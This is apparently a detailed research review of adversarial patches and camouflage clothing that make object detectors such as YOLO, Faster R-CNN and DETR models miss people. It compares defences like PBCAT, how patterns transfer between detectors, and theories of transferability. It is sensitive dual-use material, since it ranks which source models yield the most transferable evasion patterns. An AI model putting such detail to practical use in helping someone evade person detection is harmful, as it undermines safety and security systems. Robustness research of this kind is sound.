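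*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presented a version of this for object detectors. The method adds a strong disturbance to training images inside a randomly placed square on an object, but only in the parts of the square where changes affect the detector most. It also adds noise, too faint to notice, over the whole image.

The noise prepares the detector for patterned clothing, which covers much more of a person than a patch does. When Li and colleagues trained a detector with squares alone, its AP against one clothing pattern was only 1.6. Larger squares didn't fix this and could make the detector less robust, perhaps because they destroyed too much of the object's appearance.

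They tested the method mainly on Faster R-CNN with three attacks they hadn't used in training. AdvPatch is the 2019 patch method of Thys and colleagues. AdvTexture covers clothing with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT makes the clothing resemble ordinary camouflage. The clothing tests used computer-rendered people.

| Training of Faster R-CNN | Clean AP (INRIA) | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
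| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

These are white-box results, because an attacker who obtains a defended model can optimize a new pattern against it. The detector trained with PBCAT still does far better than the ordinary one. Training a detector to recognize patches was much less effective. Li and colleagues rebuilt AD-YOLO, an earlier defence of this type, on Faster R-CNN, and it reached an AP of 39.0 against AdvPatch, hardly more than the undefended model's 37.3.

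An attacker without access to the defended model does even worse. In an appendix, *PBCAT* (2025) reports a test of patches made on the ordinary Faster R-CNN with two published methods, T-SEA and NatPatch. The patches reduced that model's AP to 31.7 and 54.4, respectively. The PBCAT-trained version's AP was 90.9 and 86.3, about 5 and 9 points below its clean score. Some of this loss probably comes from covering part of the person, but the test did not include a grey patch to measure that effect.

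Ordinary retraining hardly weakened Wu and colleagues' Faster R-CNN patches, so new weights alone are unlikely to explain the PBCAT result. Training on the altered images seems to matter much more.

The loss of clean accuracy looks small. AP fell by 0.8 points on the INRIA photographs and rose from 86.4 to 92.5 on the rendered people without a pattern. But INRIA is an easy test for a detector that already scores 96, so the loss could be larger on crowded or distant scenes. Li and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss of clean accuracy and leave open whether it is unavoidable.

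The benefit also varies between architectures. PBCAT raised the AP of FCOS, a one-stage detector, only from 53.9 to 58.0 against AdvPatch, but from 0 to 55.1 against AdvTexture. It raised the AP of DN-DETR, a transformer detector, from 2.4 to 56.3 against AdvPatch, but DN-DETR reached only 16.8 against AdvTexture.

Li and colleagues didn't test any YOLO model, though they expect PBCAT to help YOLO detectors too. PBCAT starts from a backbone (the part of the network that extracts image features) already adversarially trained on a large image collection. Such backbones are available to download for the standard network in their Faster R-CNN but not yet for the custom networks in current YOLO models, and training one was beyond the scope of their work.

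## Other YOLO versions and other detector families

An operator may also run a different model, such as a newer or larger YOLO version, a two-stage detector or a transformer. Published results on these models range from almost no effect to near-total failure of the detector. Patterns made on recent YOLO models transfer well to other recent ones, while most published patterns made on YOLOv2 hardly affect versions 8, 10 and 12. Transfer between families depends heavily on which family is the source and which is the target, and on how well the pattern works on the detector it was made on. Some of the highest reported figures come from papers whose tables and text disagree.

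### Large and recent source models

The broadest comparison is a 2024 study by Bayer and colleagues. It covers 28 real-time detectors with public COCO weights, from six groups: YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS (a YOLO design found by automated search) and RT-DETR. They used INRIA photographs to optimize ten patches on each detector, for a total of 280. They then pasted the patches onto people in INRIA test images and COCO images, and measured the drop in mAP for all 28 detectors. They published the individual results as shaded cells in a chart, so the findings are available only as rankings.

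Patches made on YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models transferred best. Within a group, larger models usually gave better patches. Patches from RT-DETR, YOLO-NAS and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred far worse on both sets of images. Large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were also the most resistant to patches from other groups.

Experiments in *T-SEA* (2022) support the finding about size. They include tests of AdvPatch, the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues, in which patches made on each of eight detectors are tested on the other seven. With the detectors' clean output counted as 100, patches made on YOLOv4 reduce the other detectors' average mAP to 36.2, while patches made on its small version, YOLOv4-tiny, reduce it to 55.9. The gap between YOLOv3 and YOLOv3-tiny is narrower, at 57.2 against 61.8. A plain grey patch reduces the eight detectors' mAP to between 62 and 82.

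Patches made on RT-DETR and YOLO-NAS transferred poorly, perhaps because the method used to make them suits some architectures badly. Bayer and colleagues used nearly the same method for all 28 models, adapting one that Thys and colleagues had designed for YOLOv2. The YOLO-NAS patches were weak even against YOLO-NAS itself, and patches from nearly every other group worked better on it. The RT-DETR patches were also weak against RT-DETR itself, though it resisted YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 patches fairly well. The low transfer figures therefore don't show that these detectors have weaknesses that other models lack.

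Bayer and colleagues also looked for visible differences between strong and weak patches. They passed all 280 through an image classifier and plotted them by the features it extracted. Patches from the same group of detectors tended to lie close together, and the outlying clusters, from RT-DETR and YOLOv8-s, contained the weak patches. Colour did not distinguish weak patches from strong ones, since the YOLOv8-s patches had much the same distribution of red, green and blue as the rest.

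Their figures measure the drop in detection performance from clean images, so they include the effect of covering part of the person. This hardly matters when comparing sources on the same target, because every patch covers the same area, but it matters more when comparing targets, because some detectors may be better than others at detecting a person whose torso is covered.

In their 2026 paper, Bayer and colleagues tested how patches made on the mid-sized YOLOv10b transfer to 21 targets from YOLO versions 9 to 12. They trained YOLOv10b to withstand a first set of patches, made new patches on the hardened copy, and repeated the cycle several times, but did not harden the targets. When they trained each copy only on the latest patches, the patches from the first hardened copy lowered the targets' AP clearly more than the original patches did, but patches from later rounds tended to be weaker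 again. When they trained each copy on all earlier patches, the effect grew unevenly from round to round. They suspect that copies from the early rounds still process images much as ordinary models do. They report only averages and warn that other settings could change the results.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* uses the same source detector and the same four generations of target detectors, and it reports exact figures. Its patterns are the splinter-camouflage designs described earlier, and they cover all the clothing of computer-rendered people. The paper compares each pattern with unoptimized patterns in the same colours, which is an unusually strict control.

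| Measure | Fall in AP below the unoptimized patterns |
|---|---|
| YOLOv10b (the source), original backgrounds, average | 0.36 |
| YOLOv10b, new backgrounds, average | 0.44 |
| All targets, average | 0.37 |
| Least affected: YOLOv9e | 0.18 |
| Next: YOLOv12n | 0.27 |
| Most affected: YOLOv10s | 0.51 |

The patterns keep most or all of their effect on other models. The clear exception is YOLOv9e, the largest YOLOv9, which fits the 2024 finding that large YOLOv9 models resist best. The fall of only 0.27 for YOLOv12n, the smallest YOLO12, overstates its resistance. The smallest models score about 20 points lower than the largest even with unoptimized patterns, so their scores have less room to fall. YOLOv12n can therefore still end up with a lower score than a detector that started higher and fell further.

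Changing the colours weakened these patterns far more than changing the detector did. When the researchers repainted a pattern in another palette but kept its shapes, it performed about as poorly as an unoptimized one. The researchers urge caution about the transfer results because every pattern came from YOLOv10b.

### Old patterns on new YOLO versions

Results look very different when the source is YOLOv2. Huang and colleagues compared their 2026 method, AdvSerial, with seven earlier methods, using patterns that the original researchers had released. YOLOv2 was the only source for which patterns from all seven were available.

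AdvSerial produces a texture for clothing that covers about 85 per cent of the body. Its optimization combines flat patches pasted onto photographs, people rendered in random poses from random viewpoints, and short rendered sequences of a moving person. The sequences are meant to keep the wearer hidden for many consecutive frames. The method also joins the texture's repeated tiles along lines where the detector is least sensitive, because an ordinary seam can weaken the attack.

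The table gives part of the comparison. The success rate on YOLOv2 is the share of people missed at an overlap threshold of 0.5, and recall is the share of people the newer detectors still detect. NatPatch generates natural-looking patches, TRDPatch is a 2025 method designed to transfer, and AdvReal is an earlier clothing method by Huang's group.

| Pattern made on YOLOv2 | Success on YOLOv2 | Recall, YOLOv8n | Recall, YOLOv10n | Recall, YOLOv12n |
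|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 52.6% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| T-SEA | 46.3% | 95.4% | 97.6% | 94.7% |
| NatPatch | 69.1% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| TRDPatch | 64.8% | 94.5% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| AdvReal | 54.1% | 82.9% | 85.9% | 92.6% |
| AdvSerial | 89.7% | 63.8% | 67.1% | 92.4% |

Plain white, grey and random patterns had success rates of 13 to 17 per cent on YOLOv2. All the optimized patterns clearly beat that, so the older ones work on their source model. On the three newer models, though, every pattern from outside Huang's group leaves recall between 92 and 98 per cent. Even that small loss may not be due to the patterns, because a detector can miss a few per cent of rendered people whatever they wear, and Huang and colleagues give no clean or control figures for the newer models.

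The two strongest results are convincing even without a control. AdvSerial makes YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n miss about a third of people, and no plain pattern in the paper comes near that at the same overlap threshold. AdvReal's effect on the same two models is smaller but probably real. On YOLOv12n, both methods lower recall only about two points more than the best of the old patches, a difference too small to mean much without a control. AdvSerial is slightly less effective on YOLOv10n than on YOLOv8n, and its lead over AdvReal is 19 points on both. These figures don't support Huang and colleagues' argument that their advantage grows on YOLOv10n because that model works without non-maximum suppression.

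All three targets are the "nano" versions, the smallest in their series. If the 2024 ranking by Bayer and colleagues applies here, the larger versions would be harder to fool, at least for YOLOv10.

### Between YOLO and Faster R-CNN

Thys and colleagues reported in 2019 that their patches transferred badly to Faster R-CNN, but they gave no figures. Later studies give figures but disagree about whether transfer is easier from YOLO to Faster R-CNN or the reverse. Wu and colleagues concluded that YOLO patches transfer to Faster R-CNN, while Faster R-CNN patches are "not very effective at attacking YOLO models". The matrix in *T-SEA* and the main comparison in *DePatch* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) show the opposite. *DePatch* randomly switches off blocks of the patch during optimization so that each part has some effect without the others.

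The table shows the three studies' results for one pair of detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. All figures are AP or mAP, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Wu and colleagues measured against human labels, while the other two studies counted the detectors' clean output as 100 or nearly 100, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test | Faster R-CNN: grey patch | its own patch | YOLOv2's patch | YOLOv2: grey patch | its own patch | Faster R-CNN's patch |
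|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, R50-C4 | 45.9 | 24.5 | 21.1 | 48.0 | 10.7 | 37.9 |
| Wu and colleagues, R50-FPN | 50.0 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 48.0 | 10.7 | 22.6 |
| *T-SEA*, AdvPatch method | 61.8 | 8.6 | 39.3 | 67.8 | 5.7 | 24.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues, standard patch | not given | 22.9 | 55.0 | not given | 20.1 | 35.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues, tileable patch | not given | 28.8 | 40.0 | not given | 24.6 | 43.9 |

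The disagreement comes partly from how strong the Faster R-CNN patches were. When tested on Faster R-CNN itself, Wu and colleagues' patches removed only about half of the AP that remained under a grey patch, while those in *T-SEA* removed 86 per cent. A patch that works poorly on the detector it was trained on has little effect to transfer, so Wu and colleagues' result may reflect their Faster R-CNN patches more than the two families.

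Their general statement also hides a large difference between the two versions of Faster R-CNN. The R50-C4 patch lowers YOLOv2's AP by only 10 points below grey, while the R50-FPN patch lowers it by 25, which is 68 per cent of the effect of YOLOv2's own patch. The R50-FPN patch also retains 53 per cent on YOLOv3. R50-FPN is evidently the better of the two sources.

The *T-SEA* matrix includes grey controls, so the retained share can be calculated for the whole matrix too. On the six YOLO models, AdvPatch patches made on Faster R-CNN keep 70 to 88 per cent of the effect of each model's own patch. Patches made on the YOLO models keep 10 to 42 per cent on Faster R-CNN. YOLOv2 is the best of the YOLO sources, and the two "tiny" models are the worst.

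Cheng and colleagues found much the same with their standard patch. Their Faster R-CNN patch works about as well on YOLOv5 as a patch trained on YOLOv5, with an AP of 39.4 against 40.3. It also lowers YOLOv3's AP to 25.7, further than their YOLOv2 patch does. They suggest that Faster R-CNN is harder to fool because it produces many more candidate boxes. But when they made a tileable version of the patch for clothing, the difference between YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN roughly disappeared. The tileable YOLOv2 patch works better on Faster R-CNN than the standard one does, and the tileable Faster R-CNN patch works worse on YOLOv2. Because changing how the patch was made altered the result, the direction of easier transfer can't be a fixed property of the two families.

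The attack method also makes a large difference to transfer between YOLO versions. Cheng and colleagues tested AdvTexture, an earlier clothing pattern made on YOLOv2. It lowers AP to 36.5 on YOLOv2 but leaves it at 88.0 on YOLOv3 and 90.7 on YOLOv5. With the standard DePatch patch, also made on YOLOv2, AP is 32.1 on YOLOv3 and 60.4 on YOLOv5.

Wu and colleagues tested their patches on detectors closely related to Faster R-CNN: versions with larger backbones, Mask R-CNN (which adds outlines of objects), and the one-stage detectors RetinaNet and FCOS. All the patches lowered AP substantially. In the test by Cheng and colleagues, the standard Faster R-CNN patch left Mask R-CNN at 25.9 and RetinaNet at 29.0, while their YOLOv2 patch left them at 53.7 and 66.1. RetinaNet predicts boxes in one pass, as YOLO does, but here it behaved more like Faster R-CNN, so whether a detector is one-stage or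 two-stage doesn't reliably predict which patches will transfer to it.

### Two sets of figures that conflict

Huang and colleagues report two incompatible results for AdvSerial on Faster R-CNN. In their comparison with earlier methods, the pattern made on YOLOv2 succeeds on Faster R-CNN 76.6 to 79.2 per cent of the time at overlap thresholds up to 0.5. In their matrix of transfer between detectors, the patterns made on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 succeed on Faster R-CNN only 3.8 to 29.9 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the second result as a sharp decline caused by differences in architecture and don't mention the first.

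A difference in sample size probably doesn't explain the gap. The success rates at a threshold of 0.5 and the rates quoted from the matrix all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 525, so both tests seem to have used 525 images. The paper describes both a digital test set of 3,696 rendered images and a set of 525 real photographs, so it is not entirely clear which images the detectors were shown.

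The lower range is easier to believe. Huang and colleagues also tested the seven earlier patterns on Faster R-CNN and found success rates of 20 to 30 per cent, which agrees with the upper part of the matrix. Plain patterns had a success rate of about 6 per cent, so the 3.8 per cent at the bottom of the matrix is no better than a plain pattern would achieve. The 79 per cent figure may be correct for a particular version of the texture, but until someone reproduces it, it is weak evidence that a YOLO pattern can hide most people from Faster R-CNN.

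The seven earlier patterns also worked better against Faster R-CNN than against the new YOLO models, most of which missed only a few per cent of people. A detector of similar age from another family can therefore be easier to fool than a much later model from the same family.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports strong transfer between all the detectors it tested. Its method, TriPatch, simultaneously lowers the detector's confidence, pushes boxes away from the person and disrupts non-maximum suppression. The researchers made patches on seven YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, and tested each patch on all eight. In every combination, the detector's mAP was at most 44.3 on INRIA images and 29.8 on COCO images.

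But the paper is inconsistent about which detector is the source and which is the target. The header of the table puts the targets in the rows, and the accompanying text puts them in the columns. The choice changes the conclusion about Faster R-CNN, as these INRIA figures show:

| Combination | If the header is right | If the text is right |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO patches on Faster R-CNN | 1.2 to 36.9 | 32.2 to 44.3 |
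| Faster R-CNN patches on YOLO models | 32.2 to 44.3 | 1.2 to 36.9 |

If the header is right, TriPatch supports Wu and colleagues. If the text is right, it supports *T-SEA* and Cheng and colleagues.

The results are more consistent with the text. A detector's own patch should normally be among the most effective against it. If the targets are in the columns, the detector's own patch gives the lowest mAP for five of the eight detectors on INRIA. If the targets are in the rows, this is true only of YOLOv2, and YOLOv2's patch reduces the other seven detectors to about 1 mAP or less, beating their own patches by a wide margin. That would be an extraordinary result, and the paper doesn't mention it. The COCO half of the table doesn't distinguish the two readings, because under both of them the detector's own patch gives the lowest mAP for six of the eight detectors.

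The results also need caution because the text describes the attacks as generally more effective on INRIA, yet every detector's own patch gives a lower mAP on COCO. The experiment has no grey or random control, and Bayer and colleagues found in their 2024 tests that random noise alone reduces detector performance more on COCO than on INRIA.

The comparison with earlier methods also conflicts with the older literature. TriPatch's best result on Faster R-CNN is 28.4, and the paper lists AdvPatch at 39.4 and T-SEA at 31.2. The original *T-SEA* tests, also on INRIA, give 8.6 and 3.1 for patches made on Faster R-CNN itself. Yet four of the AdvPatch figures for YOLO models match the older paper to two decimal places, so the researchers may have copied some numbers and not others. TriPatch patches probably transfer well between YOLO models in flat images, because both readings of the table agree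 on that. But the table shouldn't count as evidence about whether patches transfer better from YOLO to Faster R-CNN or the other way.

### Transformer detectors

The available studies of transformer detectors mostly agree that patches made on YOLO models have a limited effect on DETR-type detectors, while patches made on DETR models can work well on YOLO.

In the AdvSerial matrix, patterns made on YOLO models succeed 16.2 to 61.9 per cent of the time on Deformable DETR, a successor of DETR that trains faster. Patterns made on Deformable DETR succeed about 74 per cent of the time on the YOLO models. The conflicting Faster R-CNN results cast some doubt on this matrix, so independent support is valuable.

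*Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) searches the pictures that an image generator can produce and keeps the changes that lower the detector's scores, without using the source model's internals. Because the patch comes from an image generator, it looks fairly natural. The study used five small, fast detectors, including L-DETR, and tested each detector's best patch on the others. The table gives AP on INRIA images.

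| Source of the patch | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 23.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 | 77.7 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 31.4 | 16.3 | 36.4 | 80.2 |
| YOLOv5s | 41.2 | 57.7 | 28.6 | 77.1 |
| L-DETR | 45.6 | 44.1 | 45.8 | 57.3 |

The L-DETR patch works better on all three YOLO models than on L-DETR. Lapid and colleagues didn't include a plain control, but patches from a simple random search barely worked, so they can serve as a rough substitute. With those patches, L-DETR scored 88 to 89 and the YOLO models scored between 70 and 85. Relative to these baselines, the YOLO patches have about a third of the effect on L-DETR that its own patch has, while the L-DETR patch has roughly half to two-thirds of the effect on the YOLO models that their own patches have. L-DETR being harder to fool therefore doesn't fully explain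 the difference between the two directions of transfer.

L-DETR is harder to fool, though. Lapid and colleagues also ran the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues with full access to each model. It reduced the scores of the two small YOLO models to 8.4 and 11.3 but that of L-DETR only to 85.9, hardly lower than with the failed random search. This helps explain the weak RT-DETR patches in the 2024 study by Bayer and colleagues, who used a recipe based on the same method. Whether a DETR model is a good source can depend on the method used.

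Huang and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation with five kinds of weather. The pattern made on Deformable DETR had the highest success rate of their five patterns in sunshine, fog and foggy rain. In foggy rain, its success rate was 79.2 per cent, against 68.1 per cent for the pattern made on YOLOv5 and 13.9 per cent for ordinary clothing. The results table doesn't name the target detector, but the example images show scores from YOLOv5. If YOLOv5 was the target throughout, the Deformable DETR pattern worked better against it in all five conditions than the pattern made on YOLOv5 itself.

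*UV-Attack* (2025) tested a much stronger transformer, Co-DETR, which reaches an mAP of 66 on COCO. The researchers made clothing textures on Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, and tested them on nine other detectors, including a version of Co-DETR whose backbone, Swin, is also a transformer. This version was comparatively robust, but the textures still worked better against it than two earlier methods did.

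Newer or more complex detectors are not necessarily protected. Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on Sparse4D-v3, a detector for self-driving cars that combines several cameras and successive frames. It missed 36.0 per cent of people in ordinary images and 36.2 per cent with the T-SEA or AdvReal patterns, so those two patterns had almost no effect. With AdvSerial it missed 65.8 per cent, which Huang and colleagues present as a strength of their method, but it also missed 64.6 per cent with AdvTshirt, a much older shirt pattern. AdvTshirt is one of the patterns that had almost no effect on the newer YOLO models, so it is hard to predict from one new detector how a pattern will do on another.

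### What could reconcile the studies

One possible explanation is the age of the source detector. YOLOv2 dates from 2016, and the nano models that resisted the old patches appeared between 2023 and 2025. In the Voronoi study and the 2026 study by Bayer and colleagues, the source and all the targets were from recent generations. Detector designs also changed over this period. For example, YOLOv2 scores fixed reference boxes, which YOLOv8 and its successors don't use.

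The source detector's age can't be the whole explanation, because AdvSerial's texture also came from YOLOv2 and still hid a third of people from YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n. TriPatch also supports this, since its patches made on YOLOv2 leave YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 below 16 mAP on INRIA, however one reads its table. An old source probably makes transfer harder, but a strong enough pattern can overcome some of that difficulty.

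Pattern size varies a great deal between the studies. For a person whose box is two and a half times as tall as it is wide, the patches in the 2024 study by Bayer and colleagues cover about 22 per cent of the box, and those in the main 2026 tests cover 10 per cent. AdvSerial covers most of the body. These differences make it risky to compare success rates across papers, but they don't explain why the old patches failed on new YOLO models, because Huang and colleagues gave all the patterns the same area on the rendered clothing.

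The Voronoi study tests the effect of size more directly. The researchers took patterns that they had optimized as flat patches and spread them over the clothing of rendered people. AP fell by only 0.06 to 0.08, despite the larger area. Patterns optimized on clothing from the start lowered it by 0.35 to 0.51 on the same kind of images. When the researchers used these clothing patterns as flat patches, AP fell by 0.04 to 0.07. A large area evidently helps only if the pattern was optimized for it. The two sets of patterns were also optimized on different collections of images, which may account for some of the gap.

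This makes the difference between flat and rendered tests important. In a flat test, a program pastes the whole patch, facing the camera, onto a photograph, as it did during optimization. On a rendered garment, the pattern bends around the body, and the camera sees only part of it, often from above. The T-SEA patch reduces YOLOv2 to 1.7 mAP in the flat test of its own paper, but hides only 46 per cent of people from the same detector in Huang and colleagues' test. Such a patch therefore loses much of its effect on the original detector before it is tried on a new one.

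Cheng and colleagues measured a loss of this kind without changing the detector. They pasted random sections of a repeated pattern onto people instead of the complete patch. YOLOv2's AP rose from 33 to 82 with AdvPatch and from 27 to 79 with T-SEA, not far below the 96 for random noise. With AdvTexture, which was designed for this use, AP stayed at about 37. But in Huang and colleagues' test, AdvTexture was less effective against YOLOv2 than either of the other two, so cutting and repeating can't account for all of the loss on clothing.

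The choice of measure may add to the contrast. Huang and colleagues counted people missed at a fixed confidence threshold, while most of the flat tests used AP. If a pattern lowers a detector's scores for people from 0.9 to 0.6, recall at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't change, but AP can fall because some false alarms may now rank above real people. Some of the old patches may therefore have an effect on new YOLO models that recall doesn't measure.

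No published test separates these factors. Such a test would need patterns made with one method on both YOLOv2 and a recent model, shown flat and on rendered clothing, at the same size and with the same controls. Until one exists, the 2019 patch is a poor way to check a camera running YOLO12, because it will probably do almost nothing. A pattern made on a large YOLOv9 or YOLOv10 model is a harder test and closer to what a capable attacker would use.

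## Why patterns carry over or fail

General explanations of why attacks transfer between models come mostly from research on image classifiers and on changes too faint to see. They account for how two separately trained models can share a weakness, but they only partly apply to large printed patterns. Detector researchers have added their own explanations, many of them conjectures that no experiment has tested in isolation.

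### Features that people do not notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why adversarial patterns transfer between models. It defines a feature as any number that a model can compute from an image, such as a measure of how furry an object looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if that correlation survives small deliberate changes to the image, and non-robust if such changes can reverse it. Models are trained only for accuracy, so they use both kinds, including patterns that people never notice. Two models trained on similar data probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses these features in one model will also mislead the other.

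Ilyas and colleagues faintly altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, until a standard classifier put each one in a wrong class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled. Yet a new classifier trained only on these images got 63.3 per cent of ordinary test images right when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7 per cent when every image of a class had the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10 per cent, so the perturbations must contain real information about the classes.

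Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on a set of this kind made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the set. This correlation supports the account, but it covers only five architectures. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that do not transfer and found that a classifier could learn nothing useful from them. They accept that adversarial images can have other causes.

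Later work has revised this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, so the two kinds are less separate than they seemed. More recent papers point to superposition, where a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others.

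Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested how attacks transfer between toy networks. When the inputs for different classes were unrelated, each network arranged its features in its own way, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. The share rose to 33 per cent when the inputs were correlated in pairs, and to 98 per cent when correlations across all the classes forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. A network with enough dimensions to keep its classes apart withstood all 1,000 attacks.

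Stevinson and colleagues also found that real image classifiers arrange their classes in similar ways regardless of their random starting values. This may help explain why retraining on the same data protected so few of the detectors in the 2019 tests by Wu and colleagues. Stevinson's group describes superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial weakness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses superposition to reinterpret the relabelling experiment, arguing that the perturbations teach a new classifier something because they contain overlapping pieces of useful features. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of the two accounts is correct.

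### Sensitivity, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, approached the question through the target's loss, a measure of its error on an image. For a small perturbation $\hat\delta$ made on the source, the change in the target's loss $\ell$ is roughly

$$\Delta\ell \;\approx\; \hat\delta^{\top}\,\nabla_x \ell$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ states how fast the target's loss rises as each pixel changes. The formula multiplies each pixel's change by that rate and adds up the results. If the attacker can change the image by a total distance $\varepsilon$, the best choice on the source is a step of that length along the source's own gradient. The formula then becomes

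$$\Delta\ell \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|\,\cos\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The length of the target's gradient is its sensitivity, and $\cos\alpha$ is the alignment of source and target.

Take an image with just two pixels, a target gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, and a step of length 0.1:

| Source's gradient | Alignment | Perturbation | Predicted rise in the target's loss |
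|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), same as the target | 1.00 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.50 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.48 |
| (5, 0) | 0.60 | (0.10, 0.00) | 0.30 |
| (4, −3) | 0.00 | (0.08, −0.06) | 0.00 |

The last source is as sensitive as the target, but its perturbation has no effect on the target because the gain from the first pixel cancels the loss from the second. If the target were less sensitive, with a gradient of (1.5, 2), every figure in the last column would be half as large.

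Demontis and colleagues add a factor missing from the formula, the variability of the source model's loss. They define it as the variance of that loss when the source is trained on different training sets drawn from the same kind of data. If the loss varies widely across these sets, the best perturbation for one trained source is partly specific to that model and less likely to work on others.

In experiments on handwritten digits and Android malware, alignment did correlate with how well attacks transferred. Among models of the same type, those more strongly restrained from fitting their training data closely produced attacks that transferred better, and were themselves less vulnerable to attack. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) later proved for linear models that transfer is directly related to how similar the models are.

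The finding about simple sources seems to conflict with the 2024 study by Bayer and colleagues, in which patches from larger detectors usually transferred better. But Demontis and colleagues mainly varied how strongly they regularized their models, and they warn against comparing complexity across different learning methods. A large detector may well have a smoother loss than a small one. Bayer and colleagues compared detection scores, not gradients or losses, so their study can't resolve the apparent conflict.

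### Where the formula strains for patches

The formula assumes that the gradient hardly changes between the original image and the altered one. Studies of faint perturbations often limit the change in each pixel to 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range, but a patch can turn a white shirt black, so the assumption is less likely to hold for patches.

Suppose that the target's loss in the two-pixel example also has some curvature, so that changing the pixels by $u$ and $v$ raises it by $3u + 4v - 10v^2$. The perturbation (0.08, 0.06) then raises the loss by 0.44, close to the predicted 0.48. A perturbation ten times as large, (0.8, 0.6), should raise it by 4.8 according to the formula but actually raises it by 1.2. For a change of any size, the exact expression adds up the gradient along the whole way from the original image to the altered one:

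$$\Delta\ell \;=\; \int_0^1 \hat\delta^{\top}\,\nabla_x \ell\,(x+t\hat\delta)\,dt$$

Two detectors can therefore have well-aligned gradients on a photograph of a plain shirt and still respond differently to the finished pattern. Demontis and colleagues note that the simple formula may hold for larger changes if the loss is nearly linear, but they didn't test detectors.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, the YOLOv2 patch was more effective on R50-C4 than R50-C4's own patch. This contradicts the formula, which implies that a transferred perturbation should never beat the target's own because alignment can't exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues saw something similar in attacks that corrupt training data. They explain that optimizing on a smoother source can lead to a better solution than optimizing on the target's own irregular loss. This may also be true of YOLOv2 and R50-C4, but Wu and colleagues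 didn't measure it.

Researchers usually average alignment over all the pixels of an image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) objects that this counts every pixel as active, although models trained for robustness effectively ignore many of them. For a patch, only the pixels it covers matter, and two detectors could be closely aligned on the background but not on the wearer's chest. The useful measure for a universal pattern would be alignment inside the patch, averaged over many photographs with the pattern in place.

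### An upside-down patch and other kinds of object

A test by Wu and colleagues gives more direct evidence of what a pattern exploits. They photographed people at 15 locations holding printed posters, one of which was the YOLOv2 patch turned upside down. Inverting the patch preserves its colours, its edges and the sizes of its shapes, so it should have worked about as well as the upright one if any busy picture of that kind could confuse a detector. It performed poorly, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the patches exploit specialized behaviour that the detector has learned.

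That behaviour can't be unique to YOLOv2, because the upright patch also works on other detectors. The patch seems to contain people and umbrellas, which are nearly always upright in training photographs, so detectors may share a learned response to such shapes. A simpler explanation is that the optimization presumably never turned the patch upside down, so it didn't favour a pattern that works that way.

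The second test used patches made to hide people, horses and buses, and pasted each onto all 20 kinds of object in the Pascal VOC photographs. The table gives AP for five of these kinds.

| Patch | People | Horses | Buses | Cows | TV monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 84.5 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 75.4 |
| Plain grey | 35.8 | 22.7 | 26.9 | 28.6 | 61.8 |
| Made to hide people | 5.5 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 12.4 |
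| Made to hide horses | 16.0 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 35.3 |
| Made to hide buses | 16.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 | 25.7 | 29.5 |

The person patch is more effective than plain grey on all 20 classes. It hides horses and buses better than the patches made for them, and the horse patch is less effective on horses than plain grey. Wu and colleagues suggest that the person patch works so widely because people appear in photographs alongside most other objects. Another possible reason is that some detectors use one objectness score for all classes, so lowering it affects every class at once. Neither reason explains why the horse patch is so weak. There may have been too few photographs of horses to optimize it well.

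A person-hiding patch that also makes a detector miss television sets must do more than remove features specific to people. Stevinson and colleagues found a similar effect on other classes in image classifiers. A perturbation that made a classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlap between those classes.

### Suppression or distraction

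Huang and colleagues divide patterns into those that draw the detector's response towards themselves and those that weaken its response to the person, which they call semantic feature suppression. They argue that their AdvSerial pattern works in the second way and that this gives steadier results.

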